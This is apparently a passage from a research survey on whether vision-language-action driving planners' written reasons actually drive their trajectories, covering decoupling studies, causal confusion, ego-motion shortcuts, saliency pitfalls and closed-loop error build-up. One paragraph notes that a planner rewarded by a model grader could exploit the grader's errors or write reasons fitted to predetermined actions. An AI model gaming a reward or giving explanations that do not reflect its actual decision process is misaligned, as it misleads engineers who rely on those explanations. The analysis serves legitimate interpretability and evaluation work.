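The tiny gap between the medians does not rule out real nudges. If the endpoints scatter by 4 metres because of bends, and about half the 155 scenes fall into each group, the difference between the medians has a standard error of about 0.8 metres. A true gap of 1 metre, half a metre each way, could easily go unnoticed. Measuring the offset from the lane centre as the car passes the obstacle would be a fairer test. Comparing "left" and "right" reasons in the same scene would also work, because the bend would be the same for both.

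AutoVLA's trajectories may match its reasons so often simply because both follow the driving instruction the model receives. An instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. The gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its cases were turns at junctions. This would also explain why the trajectories hardly respond when someone changes the content of the reasons.

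Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal for speed. ORION's stated intentions usually matched its actions, although the meaning of its text did not influence them. Alpamayo-1.5's stated intentions matched its actions less often near obstacles, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for braking. Checking whether a reason agrees with an action is therefore a poor substitute for editing the reason and seeing whether the action changes.

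### Song and colleagues' decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning to write reasons improves planning. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 nuPlan scenes with written reasons, and trained versions of the same vision-language model with different information. The table gives nuPlan scores out of 100 for 3-second plans and their average displacement from the human driver's path.

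| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasons, ego motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| No reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No reasons or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasons, but no ego motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Song and colleagues found that neither the written reasons nor the images made a difference to planning. They found the same pattern with a second base model and with OmniDrive. Their reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis is that current training produces reasons as a by-product, while the trajectory comes mostly from ego motion and route information. When their main model produced its trajectory, its final layer gave 27 per cent of its attention to ego motion and route information, 19 per cent to the written reason and under 2 per cent to the images, although attention weights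 are only weak evidence of influence.

Further training with reinforcement learning did not help, with scores of 92.25 and 91.74. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format, but not whether a trajectory followed its written reason.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a trained model depends on its reason. Song and colleagues partly answer this in the current version of their paper. They replaced the decision in a trained model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores fell only to 92.39 and 92.17. But a score measures the quality of a plan, so two different plans can score the same. The distance between the original and new trajectories would show more directly whether the decision affected the plan.

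If the hypothesis covers every VLA model, the results for Alpamayo-1.5 contradict it, because changing the meaning of the model's written reason changed its trajectory, and reasons that mentioned imaginary obstacles slowed it down. Chembu and colleagues found that contradictory reasons left the trajectory unchanged, but they tested this in only one scene, so their result counts for little against the other two studies. A weaker version of the hypothesis still fits Alpamayo-1.5, because deleting its reason had almost no effect.

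The training data may contribute to the problem. GPT-4.1 wrote the DriveMind reasons after receiving the human driver's future trajectory, with instructions to write as if it had not seen the trajectory. These reasons, like those in BDD-X, justify a known action. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about models that write training labels. Such models also make mistakes about causes. When Chembu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 map the causes in driving scenes, human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of the maps, most often because an object listed as a cause was irrelevant.

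### Training reasons and trajectories to agree

Several developers now train directly for agreement between the written reason and the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement-learning stage that rewards trajectories consistent with the written reason. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 model did not go through reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 did. Swapping decisions had an effect of 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times as strong in Alpamayo-1.5.

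Reinforcement learning may have caused this increase, but the comparison cannot prove it. Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in their final training, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) provides a more controlled comparison by training the same starting model with different rewards. The planner writes a scene description, a justification and a short decision such as "yield", then produces a trajectory. A trained critic called Pinocchio checks five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to trajectory, and justification to trajectory. One version of the planner received rewards for both accurate trajectories and passing these checks.

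| Reward, in addition to earlier training | Displacement from the human's path | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reason from which the trajectory is predictable | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Tests with swapped reasons | 4.20 m | 43.9% |
| Agreement with reference reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

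These results come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes were from the United States. Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points over the reward for accuracy alone, but increased the trajectory error by about 4 per cent. The reward for predictable trajectories, which resembles the one Hendricks and colleagues used for bird species, left consistency slightly lower than no extra training did. Hendricks and colleagues had only 200 species labels to distinguish, whereas a short reason leaves most of a trajectory undetermined.

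Part of the gain may come from fitting one model's judgements, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and graded the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link, but a planner can learn to exploit the remaining errors.

Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Under their stricter definition, changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan. A reward for agreement does not require this, because the planner can earn the reward either by making the trajectory follow the reasons or by writing reasons that better predict what it would have done anyway. Editing the reasons before and after the training, as Manalu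 and colleagues did, would distinguish the two.

One test used 66 scenes to which Gemini had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The Pinocchio-trained planner responded correctly in both its reason and its trajectory in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. The planner's trajectory responded correctly, whether or not its reason did, in 21 scenes (31.8 per cent), and in most of these the written reason did not properly account for the response.

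Robotics researchers are trying similar methods. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) generates several possible actions for each written plan and rewards those that match the described movement and its expected result. *ARC* (2026) trains robots on reasons that state the intended effect of each action, and reports that the action-producing part of the model attends more to the text after this training.

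According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), methods that produce written reasons alongside a trajectory use data and rewards to encourage consistency between the two, while guarantees mostly come from rule-based components outside the planner. Such a component could reject any trajectory that does not slow down when the model has written "yield", so the written decision would always constrain the trajectory. The rest of the sentence, including the pedestrian given as the reason for yielding, would still need a separate test.

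## What explanations of a single moment leave out

An image classifier labels each picture separately, so one label has no effect on the next. A driving planner produces a new trajectory several times a second. The car follows the first part of each trajectory, which changes the next camera images and ego motion the planner receives. Saliency maps, object removal, generated counterfactuals and concept scores usually explain one run of the planner and take its inputs as given. They therefore miss causes from earlier in the drive and don't show the plan's consequences. CEMA avoids part of this problem by simulating whole futures, but it needs a model of the other drivers.

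### Causal confusion

A planner that learns from recordings of human driving can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from images taken inside a car. The first network's images show the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

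More recordings of the same kind don't expose the error, because the light is on whenever the human brakes in those too. De Haan and colleagues tested this by printing a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than a network without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

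A saliency map of the network with the dashboard would highlight the brake light. The map would be correct, because the light does control that network's braking, and an engineer would probably spot the fault. A map cannot help this way when the misleading cue is outside the image. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion in which a model repeats its own previous action. In a driving planner, the previous action is part of the ego motion, which has no pixels to highlight.

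Attribution alone also can't identify causal confusion, because it measures which inputs the planner uses but not whether the human driver used the same ones. To find out, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any of its inputs switched off. They then either let it act with different combinations of inputs and keep the one that performs best, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the combinations lead to different actions. Both options need information that the recordings don't contain.

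### Hiding the car's past

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a simpler remedy. The planner, developed at Waymo, receives a top-down drawing of the scene that includes a trail of the car's past positions. A network trained on this input might stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows that the car is already slowing down. This works on recorded drives, where the human has already begun to brake, but the network would never stop when driving by itself because nothing would start the slowdown. Bansal and colleagues therefore hide the trail in half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network has to learn to use other cues for stopping.

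ChauffeurNet was trained on millions of examples with no motion history, so hiding the car's past trail gives it a familiar input. Using a standstill or steady driving as the baseline would instead give it false information. The change in the plan when the trail is hidden is therefore a fair measure of how much the planner relies on past motion. Some change is legitimate, however, because this planner cannot tell how fast the car is moving without the trail.

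### Planning on nuScenes without cameras

On nuScenes, past motion alone is enough for a good open-loop result. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduces AD-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras and receives only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a planner that uses cameras. VAD had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference was two or three of 4,819 samples. The command also reveals part of the answer, since it depends on how far the human driver moved sideways over the next three seconds.

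Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy. It does well because most of nuScenes is simple and the human driver has already reacted to the scene, so the car's recent speed reflects what the human saw. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 per cent of the data is straight driving. They also changed VAD's inputs and measured its error, its collisions with other objects and how often its plan crossed the edge of the road.

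| Change to VAD's input | Average error | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

These errors are distances from the human's path, so they only set limits on how far the plan moved. If the original plan is on average 0.37 metres from the human's path and the plan with blank cameras is 0.46 metres from it, the two plans are on average at most 0.83 metres apart. By the same reasoning, halving the speed moved the plan by at least 2.82 metres on average. The false speed therefore moved the plan more than three times as far as losing every camera did.

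A slower car covers less distance, so a strong response to speed is not a fault in itself. The weak response to blank images is more worrying, although the cameras did help VAD stay on the road. Song and colleagues propose a similar reliance on ego motion in VLA models in their decoupling hypothesis.

Newer benchmarks make this shortcut less successful. *DriveE2E* (2025) covers a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes and includes closed-loop tests. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error of the planners tested, and only 1 per cent of its closed-loop drives succeeded. These results are evidence that past motion cannot replace vision in varied traffic. They don't show that planners with cameras have stopped relying on past motion. Testing that requires changing the planners' inputs, as Li and colleagues did.

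### What a normalised saliency map hides

A saliency map can look informative even when the planner hardly uses its cameras. Yang and colleagues, for example, divide every attribution by the total over all six images, so the map always adds up to one. Suppose two planners both slow down by 2 metres per second. The images account for all of the change in planner B but only 5 per cent in planner A, where the speed history accounts for the rest. The maps for both planners would add up to one, so their totals would not show this difference.

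| Source | Planner A | Planner B | Share of the map, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.07 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 70% |
| Traffic light | 0.02 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 20% |
| Rest of the images | 0.01 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 10% |
| Speed history | 1.9 m/s | 0 m/s | Not shown |

The two maps are identical, so an engineer would conclude that both planners brake mainly for the lead car, even though removing that car would change planner A's speed by only 0.07 metres per second. The three statistics that Yang and colleagues use to predict risk would also be the same for both planners, because those statistics depend only on how the attribution is distributed.

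An attribution map left in metres per second, with a bar beside it for each non-image input, such as speed history and the route command, would let readers compare the image's influence with that of the other inputs. The image and the speed history may be partly redundant, since both indicate braking when the car is already slowing for a car ahead. Treating the history as one more object in a Shapley calculation divides the credit between them.

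Even when the vehicle's motion history is removed from the inputs, a planner that receives several frames can estimate its speed from how quickly lane markings move between them. A saliency map that highlights those markings may then look like evidence of lane keeping when the planner is using them to estimate speed. Reordering or repeating frames would help distinguish the two uses.

### Small shifts that fade or build up

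Even a correct attribution for one frame doesn't show how much an effect matters once the car is driving. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for road users that affect a planner called SparseDrive although they cannot physically get in the car's way. They removed each road user from the planner's internal representation, measured how far the plan moved, and compared this with a plausibility score based on the road user's type, distance from the car's path and time to collision. On average, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as far as a relevant one did.

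Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that displacement error cannot detect reliance on the wrong objects. Whether a shift of this size is dangerous may also depend on the planner.

Suppose a roadside poster moves the car 0.1 metres to the left at every planning step. In an open-loop test, each new frame puts the car back where the human drove, so the measured effect is always 0.1 metres. In closed loop, the next step starts from wherever the last one left the car. If $y_n$ is the offset after $n$ steps and $k$ is the fraction of an existing offset that remains after one step, then

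$$y_{n+1} = k\,y_n + 0.1, \qquad y_{20} = 0.1 \times \frac{1-k^{20}}{1-k} \quad (k \neq 1).$$

| How the planner treats an existing offset | $k$ | Offset after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it | 0.5 | 0.20 m |
| Corrects a tenth of it | 0.9 | 0.88 m |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 2.00 m |
| Increases it by a tenth | 1.1 | 5.73 m |

A saliency map, an object removal test or a concept score for a single moment could be exactly the same for a planner that corrects half of its offset from the lane centre and one that makes no correction. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. The first planner stays well inside the lane, while the second ends up partly in the next lane.

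The value of $k$ depends partly on training. Bansal and colleagues found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough, because small errors took their network into situations the human driver had never been in. They added examples in which the car starts up to half a metre off its path in each direction, with its heading turned by up to 60 degrees, and then returns smoothly. An engineer could estimate $k$ in a simulator by moving the car off its path and measuring what fraction of the offset remains after the next step. If $k$ is below 1 and stays roughly constant, a repeated shift of $s$ metres settles at $s/(1-k)$, so the engineer could use an open-loop attribution to roughly forecast the effect on the drive.

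Effects on speed can also build up. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Alpamayo-1.5, a reason that mentioned an imaginary car moved the planned position at 2 seconds back by 0.39 metres in a single plan. Constant braking of that strength would leave the car about 3.4 metres behind after 5.9 seconds, but in the closed-loop drive it was 20.1 metres behind. The comparison is rough because the single-plan figure is an average, but it suggests that repeated planning made the effect much larger.

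Corrections can also come from outside the planner, for example from a safety system that overrides it. A closed-loop test should record such interventions, or a serious effect on the planner will look harmless.

### When the decisive moment came earlier

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road 3 seconds before the impact. With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 1 second before the impact. The planner started braking only half a second before. The failure happened during the two seconds when the car could still have stopped. An engineer who examines only the frame where braking starts will miss this failure, and a saliency map of that frame looks reassuring because it highlights the pedestrian.

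An earlier cause can also reach the current frame through the speed history. Suppose a planner smooths its braking with the rule

$$b_t = 0.95\,b_{t-1} + 0.05\,p_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the braking at step $t$ and $p_t$ is the braking that the current images call for. A stopped vehicle that calls for 3 metres per second squared comes into view while the car is not braking. After 20 steps, the car brakes at 1.92 metres per second squared, of which the current images contribute 0.15 and the history 1.77. An attribution for that frame gives the history 92 per cent of the credit, yet all of the braking goes back to images of the stopped vehicle. A copycat planner could have a similar attribution in a recording where the human brakes, but on its own it would never have started to brake. Distinguishing the two requires going back to the step where the braking began.

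Reinforcement learning has methods for finding important moments in a long sequence. Gajcin and Dusparic list behaviour summaries by Amir and Amir, who choose the moments at which the agent's decision matters most by its own estimate:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is again the agent's expected future reward. On an empty road, most actions lead to similar rewards and $I$ is small, while near a pedestrian crossing it may be large. But $I$ depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent fails to detect the pedestrian, its estimates for braking and driving on will be nearly equal, so the summary will leave out the moment of the error. Rerunning the scene in a simulator, with the car braking at successively earlier moments, would show the last point at which it could have avoided the collision, without relying on those estimates.

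### Attribution over a whole robot task

Robotics offers the closest precedent for attributing an outcome to inputs over time. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) studies a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls a robot arm. It divides a successful attempt at a task into phases at the points where the robot's movements change, then pairs each phase with each type of input to form blocks. One block, for example, is the wrist camera during the approach. The other inputs are a second camera, the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and the written instruction.

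To test a set of blocks, Kim and Park replace the inputs in the other blocks, for instance with an average image, and rerun the task from the start. The robot's altered movements then produce new images, as they would in reality. Kim and Park explain whether the task succeeds by computing a Shapley value for each block from 128 random orderings of the blocks.

The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. The method identified the information needed for success more faithfully than a method that measured only the immediate change in the robot's action. When two blocks were partly redundant and the earlier one was missing, the later one contributed about 3.3 times as much as usual.

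Kim and Park distinguish two ways of recovering from a missing input. In behavioural recovery, the robot's path returns towards the original one. In functional recovery, a later input helps the task succeed despite the earlier loss. Suppose a robot succeeds in 100 per cent of runs with all its inputs, 90 per cent without a late camera view, 80 per cent without an early one and 30 per cent without either. The late view adds 50 percentage points when the early one is missing but only 10 otherwise, so it compensates for the loss. Similarly, a car could miss a lane change and still reach its destination by another route. The effect would look large on a displacement measure, even though the drive succeeded.

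The method would need changes before it could explain a driving planner. It explains only successes, whereas engineers mostly want to understand failures. Its phases also stay at fixed times, so if a change delays the car by 3 seconds, the block meant for a junction may begin before the car gets there. Tying phases to positions on the route would avoid this. The method also needs a lot of simulation. Four phases and four types of input make 16 blocks, and going through them in 128 orders takes 2,176 runs, or about 12 hours of simulated driving for a 20-second scene.

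### Closed-loop tests on driving planners

Very few studies have tested explanations of driving planners in closed loop. Nguyen and colleagues' work with inserted reasons and the road tests of CW-Net are partial examples. *Learning to Explain While Planning* comes closest to a systematic test because it compares rule pressures with later risk. On the validation scenes, the estimated pressures correlated with later risk at 0.32 for progress, 0.30 for speed and 0.23 for lane keeping, but only 0.16 for collisions.

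The study measures risk over a period that begins at the frame being explained, so a high collision pressure counts as a correct warning even if the car is already too close to another vehicle. The study's control, which shuffles the pressures in time, does not rule this out. A stricter control would be a forecast that assumes the current risk will continue. Changing the cause given in an explanation and then letting the car drive on would test the explanation itself.

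Other recent work provides material for such tests. *BranchDrive* (2026) runs several ways of driving from the same starting moment and records each outcome, so researchers can compare the consequences of different decisions. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a simulator in which icons on the camera images depend on the driver's actions, much like the brake light on the dashboard. It aims to train networks to ignore the icons, but the same images could test explanations because the misleading cue is known in advance. If a network relies on an icon, a saliency method should highlight it, and removing it during a closed-loop drive should change how the car behaves.
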